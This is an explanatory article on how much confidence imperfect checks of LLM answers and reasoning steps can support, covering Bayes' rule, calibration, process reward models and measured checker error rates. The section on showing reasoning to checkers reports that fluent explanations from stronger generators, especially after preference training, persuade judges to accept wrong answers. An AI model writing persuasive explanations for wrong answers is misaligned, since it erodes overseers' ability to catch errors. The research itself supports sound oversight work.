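# Reaching high confidence in machine-generated answers with imperfect checks of answers and reasoning steps

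## Why checking the answer and checking each step can both leave doubt

Most large language models write out some reasoning before they give an answer, and either the reasoning or the answer can be wrong. In most uses nobody has the correct answer to hand, so people who want to rely on these systems add checks, such as a second call to a language model, a program that runs the generated code, a proof assistant, or a person who reads the work. These checks can also be wrong. How much confidence a set of fallible checks can support is a version of John von Neumann's old question of how to build something reliable out of unreliable parts. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) takes up this question for problem-solvers of any kind, human or machine.

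In October 2022 the research organisation Ought released a programming tutorial on breaking reasoning tasks into small, mostly independent pieces. The tutorial was meant to advance process-based supervision, in which people oversee the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its results (Ought, 2022). Its chapter on checking, *Verifiers*, starts from the observation that checking whether a solution is correct is often easier than finding one. The tutorial then applies two simple checks to a small problem, and neither gives much reassurance.

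### The cookie problem

In *Factored Cognition Primer*, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) used a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches" of cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The correct answer is 6, and the reasoning takes four short steps. They had a language model judge the answer alone, then the answer with its reasoning, then each step.

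| What the model judged | Probability it gave to "Yes, this is correct" |
|---|---|
| The bare answer, 6 | 0.067 |
| The answer with its reasoning | 0.32 |
| Step 1: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| Step 2: 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| Step 3: 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| Step 4: so the final answer is 6 | 0.83 |

The answer and all four steps are correct, but when the model saw the answer alone, it gave it only about a one in fifteen chance of being correct. When the model also saw the reasoning, that estimate rose to 0.32, still below one half. The step scores look better individually, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues multiply them to get the probability that the whole argument is correct, and the product is 0.18.

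Checking the answer does not yield a high probability that it is correct. Neither does checking the steps, and longer arguments should do worse, because each extra step lowers the product of the probabilities. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps* leaves readers to work out how anyone could confidently conclude that an answer is correct.

To score an answer, the program shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next word, regardless of which word it would have produced. Ought's *Checking answers* explains that a probability is preferable to a plain verdict because a program can then show only the answers that exceed some threshold. To score a step, the program shows the model the question and the reasoning so far, and asks whether the last step is correct "assuming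 that the previous steps are correct".

Gulati and Wunder (2026) still use the readout in *Auditing the Judge*. They compute it as q(Yes) / (q(Yes) + q(No)), where q is the probability the model gives to each word at the point of the verdict. They treat the score as a way to decide which answers deserve a closer look, and add that it does not itself establish correctness.

The scores are old. The tutorial's default model was usually GPT-3, and when asked to solve the cookie problem in the same tutorial, the default model answers 12. Current models solve problems like this easily, so the scores don't show what a checker can do in 2026. The case is still useful because someone who did not already know the answer could not tell from the string of low and middling scores whether the argument or the check was bad.

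### Errors, base rates and Bayes' rule

The *generator* is the model that produces the answer and its reasoning. A *checker* is anything that judges an answer or a step, whether a model, a program, a proof assistant or a person. Many papers call it a "verifier". An *answer-level check* judges the whole answer, with or without seeing the reasoning. The checks behind 0.067 and 0.32 were of this kind. A *step-level check* judges one step, assuming the earlier steps are correct.

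To reach 12, the model counted 8 batches of 24 cookies, multiplied to get 192, and divided by 16. It misread the question by using the "2" twice. The multiplication and division that follow are correct given the earlier steps, so a checker that takes those steps as given should pass them and flag only the step where the misreading enters. After an error, though, it is unclear what "correct" means for the later steps, so *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a solution by the position of its first wrong step.

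A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. For steps, these are called the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Both rates depend on what counts as correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that passing a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the goal was valid reasoning, but not an error if only the final answer mattered.

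With a graded score, the error rates also depend on the user's cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the cookie checker rejects the correct answer both with and without the reasoning, yet it passes all four steps. The same step scores therefore give a clean pass when each is compared with the cut-off, but 18% under another rule. How to combine step verdicts is discussed later.

Neither error rate is the number that a user wants. The user wants to know how likely *this* answer is to be correct now that it has passed. That depends on the *base rate* as well, which is the share of answers that are correct before any check. Bayes' rule connects the three most simply when it uses odds, meaning the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong:

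odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a checker's verdict is how many times more often that verdict occurs for correct answers than for wrong ones. For an acceptance, it is (1 − false rejection rate) / false acceptance rate. For a rejection, it is false rejection rate / (1 − false acceptance rate). Aksu proves the formula for an acceptance, assuming that the checker's errors do not depend on the generator's, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. If the generator tends to make the mistakes that the checker misses, an error rate measured on a different set of answers is the wrong one to use.

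In an earlier experiment, Ought (2020) had experts write claims about film reviews and support each one with a small tree of evidence. Participants then judged single steps of a tree without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if every step did. Of the 24 true claims, 10 passed (42%), and of the 25 false ones, 1 passed (4%), so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 10. A pass raised the odds that a claim was true from roughly even (24 to 25) to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one claim in ten had been true to begin with, a pass would have raised the probability to about 54%.

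A rejection was much less informative in that experiment. True claims failed 58% of the time and false ones 96%, a ratio of 0.6, so a rejection lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 49% to 37%. The figure of 10 is also fragile. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and one more false claim passing would have halved that figure.

Model checkers vary just as widely, and the variation does not track how often they are wrong overall. From two of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey:

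- A language model that judged answers to maths problems passed 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which takes an even chance to 71%.
- A scoring model trained for maths, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its acceptance has a ratio of about 30, which takes an even chance to 97%.

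The second checker throws away more than twice as many correct answers, and its acceptances are worth far more. (This is not a fair contest between the two. The wrong answers in the second study were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to catch.)

When errors are rare, even a decent check can raise mostly false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied model checkers that look for invented citations. Under the realistic assumption that 2% of citations are invented, only 16.3% of the best independent checker's flags were correct. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplied the odds that a citation was invented by more than nine, but there were so many genuine citations that about five flags in six were still false alarms.

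### What the product of 0.18 assumes

Multiplying the step scores is a legitimate way to estimate the probability that all four steps are correct. That probability equals the probability that step 1 is correct, times the probability that step 2 is correct if step 1 is, and so on. This holds exactly, even when the steps aren't independent, because each factor takes the earlier steps as given. Ought asks for this conditional probability in its prompt.

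Reading the scores as each step's overall chance of being correct would give only a range for the whole chain. Aksu shows that if a chain is correct only when every step is, its chance of being correct lies between one minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities and the reliability of the weakest step. For the cookie steps, that range is 0 to 0.51, so this reading would not support the argument either.

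The conditional reading works only if the scores are *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that 57% of all the steps the checker scores at 0.57 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The cookie scores don't look calibrated. Step 4 restates the result of step 3, so it is almost certainly correct if step 3 is, but the model gave it 0.83. Steps 2 and 3 are plain arithmetic, which is either right or wrong, and they got 0.57 and 0.51. Only step 1 leaves room for reasonable doubt, because it has to interpret the odd phrase "4x 2 dozen batches", yet it scored higher than either arithmetic step. If one accepts 0.76 for step 1 and gives the other three the near-certainty they deserve, the product is about 0.76. Nearly all of the drop from there to 0.18 comes from the checker scoring the arithmetic too low.

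Multiplying the scores of individual steps makes calibration errors worse as arguments get longer. Suppose a checker gives every sound step 0.95. A flawless twenty-step argument then scores 0.36. If its author merges the steps in pairs and the checker still gives each merged step 0.95, the same argument scores 0.60. Calibrated scores would not behave like this, because the score for a merged step would equal the product of the scores for its two halves.

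The problem persists in newer models. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the same kind of readout with a 27-billion-parameter model on 16,548 labelled steps from solutions to maths problems. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score in a bin and the share of its steps that are correct. Fitting the scores to 100 labelled solutions reduced this error from 0.211 to 0.015. The fit did not change the ranking of the steps, and a randomly chosen correct step outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time both before and after.

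The raw scores therefore held a good deal of information about which steps were correct, but their scale made them unsuitable for multiplying together. Raising every score would not be a general fix, because other checkers score too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to score partial solutions often overestimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, especially on problems harder than those they trained on. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on scientific questions. Many gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, and these probabilities had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were correct.

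### How likely the argument is, and how much the verdict adds

Readers can easily confuse the probability that the argument is sound, all things considered, with the strength of the evidence from the checker's score of 0.18. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, so a low score can be strong evidence *in favour* of an argument. Suppose that this checker gives a product near 0.18 to one in five sound four-step arguments, but to only one in fifty flawed ones, because flawed ones usually score lower still. (These rates are invented, as nobody measured them for the Primer's model.) Then a product of 0.18 multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 10, and an argument that started at even odds is now 91% likely to be sound.

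Conversely, a checker can be perfectly calibrated without providing any evidence about the answer. In discussing how such metrics can mislead, Park and colleagues point out that this is true of a checker that ignores the answer and always outputs the base rate. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the user learns nothing from running it.

Calibration also does not determine a checker's error rates. *E-valuator* (2025) shows this with a toy example, adapted here with round numbers. A calibrated checker assigns a score of 0.005 to 10,000 answers, of which 50 are correct, and a score of 0.5 to another 100 answers, of which 50 are also correct. A user who rejects every answer scored at or below 0.01 loses half of the correct answers, though they might expect to lose only about 1%.

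A calibrated score depends on the base rate of correct answers in the calibration data, so it becomes inaccurate when that rate changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their checker on answers of mixed difficulty. On a batch of hard problems where only 17% of the answers were correct, its average score was 0.28. Bayes' rule can adjust a score for a new base rate. If a checker is calibrated where half of the answers are correct, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. Where 17% of the answers are correct, the same ratio gives only a 45% probability that the answer is correct.

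Even that conversion holds only if the ratio stays the same as problems get harder, and it may not. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker working without a reference answer rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

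## Checking the whole answer

Checking a whole answer can require as little as one extra word of output from a model, or several times as much computation as producing the answer did. Four procedures are common.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Question and answer, with or without the reasoning | "Yes" or "No", or the probability of "Yes" | One reading and one word |
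| Trained scorer | Question and full solution | A score | One reading, after training on many labelled solutions |
| Comparing several solutions | The question alone | The most common final answer, and the share of solutions that reach it | One full solution per sample |
| Reasoning checker | Question and full solution | A written critique, then a verdict | One long text per run |

### Direct verdicts and trained scorers

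The cookie problem used the procedure that takes the least compute, a direct verdict with no working. Letting a model write out its working first can make its verdicts more accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models judge bare answers to 40 competition-level maths problems. The verdicts were right 55% of the time when the models had to answer at once, and 85% when they could first write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working. The 55% is low partly because the researchers picked problems on which direct verdicts would be right about half the time. Even so, the working corrected at least two thirds of the wrong verdicts.

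Asking the generator to check its own answer is convenient but adds limited confidence. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, told ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then had each model assess what it had written. Agreement between the instruction and the later assessment averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Higher agreement did not indicate reliability, since on clinical cases where physicians had confirmed the errors, the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of those errors.

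Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, suggest why self-checks gain so little with recent models, which already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. (Checkers from another model family tend to do better, as a later section explains.)

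An *outcome reward model* is a scorer trained only to predict whether a solution is correct. The design goes back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, whose *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) also introduced GSM8K, the source of the cookie problem. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer matched the key, and trained a second model to predict the label. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one that the second model scored highest. With this check, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered without it.

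A scorer takes little compute to run because it doesn't generate text. Most of the resources go into collecting labelled solutions for training, similar to the ones it will score. The labels also limit what the scorer can learn. If they record only whether the final answer was right, it learns to treat a lucky guess as a good solution.

### Comparing several solutions

Comparing final answers needs no checker. The user runs the generator several times with some randomness, extracts each final answer, and takes the most common one. This method is called *self-consistency*, or majority voting, and Lu and colleagues credit it to Wang and colleagues (2023). The share of solutions that reach the most common answer serves as a rough confidence score.

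A program that compares answers can split the vote if it fails to recognise that two answers, such as "1/2" and "0.5", are the same. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers recognised between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the original.

The more serious limit is that voting cannot remove a mistake the generator makes most of the time. With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer the generator gives most often. If a model usually reads the "2" in the cookie problem twice, the winning answer will be 12, and more samples will make it look more reliable.

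Wu, Kong and colleagues (*OPV*, 2025) measured how much voting improves accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. A mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was right 55.9% of the time with one solution and 63.8% of the time with a vote among eight. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 76.7% of the problems. The right answer therefore appeared but lost the vote on about one problem in eight, and it never appeared on nearly a quarter of them. For the stronger gpt-oss-120b, voting raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93.3%.

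### Error rates of reasoning checkers

A reasoning checker writes an analysis before giving its verdict. *FAPO* (2025) uses a typical whole-solution prompt, under which the model critiques a solution step by step and finishes with "True" or "False". This is still an answer-level check, because the verdict covers the whole solution.

That prompt also includes the correct answer, which someone deciding whether to trust an answer does not have. Error rates measured with an answer key can therefore be too low. On a set of expert-labelled solutions that Wu and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-R1-0528 judged 78.3% correctly with the key and 71.7% without it. On an older and easier set, the key made almost no difference.

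In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Mathematicians had judged each proof valid or invalid, and the checkers could write up to 128,000 tokens per verdict. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to the measured rates, assuming a proof has a 50% chance of being valid before it is checked.

| Checker | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Chance valid after acceptance | Chance valid after rejection |
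|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 75% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 65% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 61% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 61% | 9% |

None of these acceptances would justify relying on a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 passed most of the invalid proofs, so if a proof has an even chance of being valid, the model's acceptance barely raises that chance. But its rejections are stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's because it rarely rejects a valid proof. A user who wants to discard invalid proofs without losing many valid ones might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 is the better choice for relying on the proofs that pass.

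GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for pedantic reasons such as conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. Its rejections of invalid proofs were also less sound than they appear in the table. When Kong and colleagues required the checker to give the right reason as well as the right verdict, its success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so the stated reason was wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

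These rates are probably worse than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues filtered out the easy cases. They ran a smaller model on each proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used olympiad proofs without that filter and got better results. Even at a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid ones rejected. Its rates in the table average to 71.5%.

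The grading prompt also affects accuracy. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs. They suggest that checking each line in isolation misses other parts of the proof that resolve an apparent gap.

They also describe two common ways that checkers come to accept flawed proofs. In one, the checker repeats the flawed argument in its own analysis and endorses it. In the other, it fills in a missing justification itself, then accepts the proof as if the justification had been there all along. One of their prompts makes use of this second failure by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

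### Harder problems and stronger generators

The contrast between easy and hard problems at the end of the previous section comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models, each as both generator and checker, on maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. False rejections rose steadily with difficulty, while false acceptances showed no clear trend. In that contrast, the share of correct answers accepted fell from 99.4% on easy problems to 51% on hard ones. If the false acceptance rate stays the same, a fall of that size roughly halves the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. The base rate of correct answers is usually lower on hard problems too, so the odds that an answer is correct start lower and an acceptance raises them less.

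Checkers appear to reject correct answers because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When a checker's own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer for not matching. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

Kong and colleagues' results fit this for strict checkers. On 91 proofs from doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected about 47% of the valid proofs, compared with 21% of those in the full set, and it did no worse on the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still rejected fewer than 4% of the valid proofs, so harder problems do not make every checker reject many more valid proofs.

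False acceptances depend more on which model wrote the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' maths tests, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a checker can spot, whereas strong ones make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution looks correct. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer checkers catch more, but newer generators also make subtler errors. An error rate measured on last year's generator is therefore likely to understate how often the checker will be wrong about a newer generator's answers.

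### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A solution can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Comparing its final answer with those of other solutions or with an answer key won't detect this.

Wu and colleagues estimated how often flawed solutions pass a check of the final answer, using a public collection of 674,000 maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that had been checked only in that way. They ran their own checker eight times on each solution and flagged the roughly 8% in which at least six runs reported an error. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed errors in 44, which gives an estimate of 7.0% for the whole collection. About half of the 50 contained logical errors, and many of the others changed the problem or added a condition to it. The true rate is probably higher than 7%, since nobody looked for flaws in the solutions that the checker did not flag.

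The share of correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning can be much larger on problems whose answers are easy to guess. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which every correct answer from a baseline model rested on invalid reasoning. It then tested stronger models on the same questions. Invalid reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen for the baseline model's invalid reasoning, these figures are poor estimates of a general rate, but they show that stronger models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning.

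Passing such a solution is a false acceptance only if the user needs valid reasoning, for example to publish the proof or reuse the method on another problem.

### Whether the checker should see the reasoning

A checker that sees only "12" as the answer to the cookie problem has to solve the problem again. If it also sees the reasoning, it can look for the place where the reasoning uses the "2" twice. In Zhu and colleagues' small experiment, the models that had a scratchpad judged 85% of answers correctly without seeing the reasoning and 91% when they saw it.

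Seeing the reasoning did not help people in the same experiment. Nineteen undergraduates judged 83.6% of the bare answers correctly and 80.9% of the answers that came with reasoning. With 152 judgements in each condition, the gap is only about four judgements, which is weak evidence that the reasoning hurt. The result suggests that people who can check an answer themselves gain little from an explanation.

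Explanations can persuade judges to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In a larger comparison, Zhu and colleagues had the same small models judge answers alone and then judge them again with the generator's explanation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, 28% of Grok-4's answers were wrong. Of the answers they had first rejected, the judges accepted 80% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones after seeing Grok-4's explanations. The likelihood ratio of such a change of mind is only about 1.1. With explanations by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the judges accepted 34% of the wrong answers they had first rejected and 58% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.7.

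The judges had a scratchpad when they saw only the answer but not when they saw the explanation, so some of the shift may come from having less room to think. That can't explain the difference between Grok-4 and Llama, because the judges worked under the same conditions for both. Strong generators also don't always mislead the judges. On competition maths, the judges saw Llama 4 Maverick's explanations and still caught about 80% of its wrong answers, although there were only about 19 wrong answers in total.

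Part of the persuasiveness may come from training. Zhu and colleagues compared one model, Tulu3.1-8B, before and after a stage that trains it towards responses people prefer. They looked at its wrong GSM8K answers that had already passed the bare-answer check. When the judges saw the explanations, they accepted 28% of these answers from before that stage and 40% from after it.

Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help the judges, but adding outside information did. For maths, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the solution with other sampled solutions and mark the disagreements. This raised the judges' accuracy by 2 to 8 points, with equal weight given to right and wrong answers and to easy and hard cases. The same method did not work consistently for factual questions, but notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised accuracy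 by 3 to 9 points.

It is therefore better to show the reasoning to a checker that has enough space to work through it, and to give the checker something other than the generator's own account to compare it with. It also helps to record the checker's verdict on the answer alone. If the checker rejects the answer alone but accepts it after reading a fluent explanation, the answer needs a closer look.

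### Choosing a procedure

Comparing several solutions is a sensible first check for short answers with a definite form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It needs no training, and users can spend more effort on questions where the solutions disagree. A reasoning checker can then help with errors that the generator repeats. Wu and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by how often their checker passed it, which beat plain voting by an average of 6.1 points for smaller models and 2.3 for the strongest. This required running the checker 16 times on each of eight solutions, or 128 times in total. On a 30-problem exam, 2.3 points is less than one problem, so the extra runs are hard to justify for an easy question put to a strong model.

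A checker without access to sources is less useful for factual questions, even though their answers are also short. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more on maths and logic puzzles than on tests of knowledge. A checker can confirm that a Sudoku grid obeys the rules without being able to fill one in, but confirming an obscure fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. The check should therefore compare the claim with a source.

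Proofs and open-ended work have no final answer to count, so the practical choice is a reasoning checker. For writing or advice, the checker has to judge against a list of criteria, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the criteria themselves can be wrong. For proofs, training on expert judgements seems worth the expense. Kong and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted a proof only if every run did. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 15.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 20.6% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 20.0% and rejected 36.8%. If a proof has an even chance of being valid before checking, it is 84% likely to be valid once the trained checker accepts it, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5.

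## Checking each step of the reasoning

A checker that gives one verdict on a whole solution can miss a wrong step, so a step-level check requires a separate verdict on each step. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines the procedure formally. The user divides the reasoning into steps and runs the checker on the question with step 1, then on the question with steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each time, the checker gives a verdict on the newest step. The solution passes if every step passes. Otherwise, the check reports the first step that failed and ignores any verdicts on later steps.

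Many checkers read the full solution once and give either the number of the first wrong step or a code for "no error". This takes one call instead of one per step.

The check can err by stopping at a correct step, or by passing a wrong step and stopping later or not at all. Balcan and colleagues argue that passing a wrong step is often worse, because a system may build on the mistake, whereas after a false alarm it can have the generator try again.

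*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier error becomes visible. For example, if a checker accepted the misreading in the cookie problem but rejected the implausible total of 192 cookies, repairing the total would not correct the misreading.

### Process reward models

A *process reward model*, the step-level counterpart of the outcome reward model, gives a score at the end of each step. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, each step in the training data is labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict these labels.

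Uesato and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), and Balcan and colleagues credit them with showing that it makes reasoning correct more often. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people label individual steps, released the labels as the PRM800K dataset, and found that supervising the steps worked better than supervising only the outcome. Both teams used their models to choose among complete solutions, which requires a good ranking. But a scorer can rank solutions well and still pass many wrong ones at any given cut-off.

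Experts take a long time to label reasoning steps. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. A common substitute is to have the generator finish the solution several times from a given step and check whether it reaches the known answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, describe a version that labels a step correct if at least one continuation reaches that answer. With 10,000 problems, ten solutions per problem and eight steps per solution, even one continuation per step requires 800,000 continuations. *SAPO* reduces the computation needed for labelling by a factor of two to three by finding the sharpest drop in a scorer's step scores and running continuations only from the two steps on either side of it.

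These labels measure whether a step can lead to a correct answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. If the generator makes a mistake and one continuation happens to repair it, the faulty step is labeled "correct". Conversely, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that a step which merely restates the problem can score highly for correctness while the solution remains unlikely to succeed. Someone deciding whether to rely on a finished argument needs to know whether its steps are correct.

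In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2026) label steps as true or false without using continuations. They search for the set of labels that best fits the known answer, then train a checker on those labels. Most of their tests used synthetic reasoning, so it is unclear how well the method works on real mistakes.

### From step scores to one verdict

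Three rules for combining the step scores are common: multiplying them, taking the lowest, or rejecting the solution if any step scores below a cut-off. These rules can give very different results. In the earlier example of twenty steps that each score 0.95, the product is only 0.36, but the lowest score is 0.95 and every step passes a cut-off of 0.5.

Multiplying the step scores requires them to be calibrated. The minimum score is never lower than the product, so it overstates the chance that the whole argument is correct unless nearly all the doubt lies in one step. It is still useful for ranking solutions when the scores aren't probabilities. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for models whose scores have no fixed scale. Earlier work also often took the minimum, according to *Stop Summation*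 (2025).

Neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores suits a model trained on sampled continuations. Each of its scores estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If that chance is 0.5 throughout a ten-step solution, the product is about 0.001. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using only the last score for these models, which worked much better in its tests than the product or the minimum. The opposite held for models trained on labels from people or from a judging model.

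Averaging step scores is unsuitable for deciding whether to accept an argument, because an argument with nine perfect steps and one that is certainly wrong still averages 0.9. Chen and colleagues use the average for a different purpose, to rank solutions for training.

Aksu's lower limit on a chain's chance of being correct, mentioned earlier, needs no assumption about how errors in different steps are related. Put in terms of errors, it is:

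chance that at least one step is wrong ≤ sum of the steps' error chances

The chance that an argument contains a wrong step is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. The sum can be too high because it counts a case with two wrong steps twice. If ten steps each have a 1% chance of error, the argument is at least 90% likely to have no wrong steps. To guarantee 95% for a twenty-step argument this way, the chance of error must average no more than 0.25% per step. If each of the twenty steps has a 5% chance of error, the sum is 100%, which gives no assurance.

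### What a clean pass is worth

The rule "reject if any step is flagged" needs only yes-or-no verdicts, which makes its value as evidence easy to work out. Suppose that a checker has a false alarm rate *f* and a miss rate *m* per step, and that its verdicts on different steps are independent. For a solution with *n* steps:

- a correct solution passes with probability (1 − f)^n
- a solution with one wrong step passes with probability m × (1 − f)^(n − 1)
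- the likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore (1 − f) / m

The length cancels out because both solutions have n − 1 correct steps that must pass without a false alarm. Only the remaining step helps to tell the solutions apart.

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and misses 30% of wrong ones, a ten-step solution passes every check 82% of the time when it is correct and 25% of the time when it has one wrong step. A correct solution is therefore 3.3 times as likely to pass as one with a single wrong step, so passing raises an even chance of being correct to 77%. The ratio would be the same for a hundred steps.

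The table shows other effects of solution length, using the same checker and assuming the generator gets 3% of steps wrong. The last column assumes that every wrong solution has only one wrong step, which is the hardest case to catch.

| Steps | Correct solutions that pass | Solutions with one wrong step that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance correct before the check | Chance correct after a pass (at least) |
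|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 28% | 3.3 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 25% | 3.3 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% | 3.3 | 54% | 80% |
| 40 | 45% | 14% | 3.3 | 30% | 58% |

Longer solutions that pass the checks are therefore less trustworthy than shorter ones that pass, because they were less likely to be correct before checking. The user also loses more correct long solutions to false alarms. Real generators go wrong more often over long procedures. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on multi-step arithmetic. In ten models that showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in five-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones.

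A rejection, unlike a pass, becomes weaker evidence as solutions get longer. At ten steps, this checker rejects 18% of correct solutions and 75% of those with one wrong step, so a rejection lowers the probability that a solution is correct from 50% to 20%. At forty steps, it rejects 55% of correct solutions and 86% of those with one wrong step, so a rejection lowers that probability from 50% to only 39%.

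Under the formula, lowering the miss rate raises the ratio more than removing false alarms does. Halving the miss rate would double the ratio from 3.27 to 6.5. Removing every false alarm would raise it only to 3.33, although it would keep many correct solutions from being rejected. If a wrong solution has two separate wrong steps, the checker has to miss both to accept it, and the ratio is squared to about 10.7.

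### Measured error rates

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, was for some time the standard test of whether a checker can find the first error in a solution. It consists of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. The test is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good checkers. Wu and colleagues found that most reasoning models detected almost perfectly whether a solution contained an error, partly because the solutions came from older models that made elementary mistakes.

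Hard2Verify is harder than ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent competition problems, mostly proofs, and had mathematicians label every step in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Only 42 of the solutions were correct throughout. A process reward model that scored 78 out of 100 at finding first errors on ProcessBench scored 37 on Hard2Verify.

The table applies the "reject if any step is flagged" rule to their results, with likelihood ratios calculated from the pass rates.

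| Checker | False alarm rate per step | Miss rate per step | Correct solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 21.3% | 85.7% | 6.3% | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% | 81.0% | 9.5% | 8.5 |
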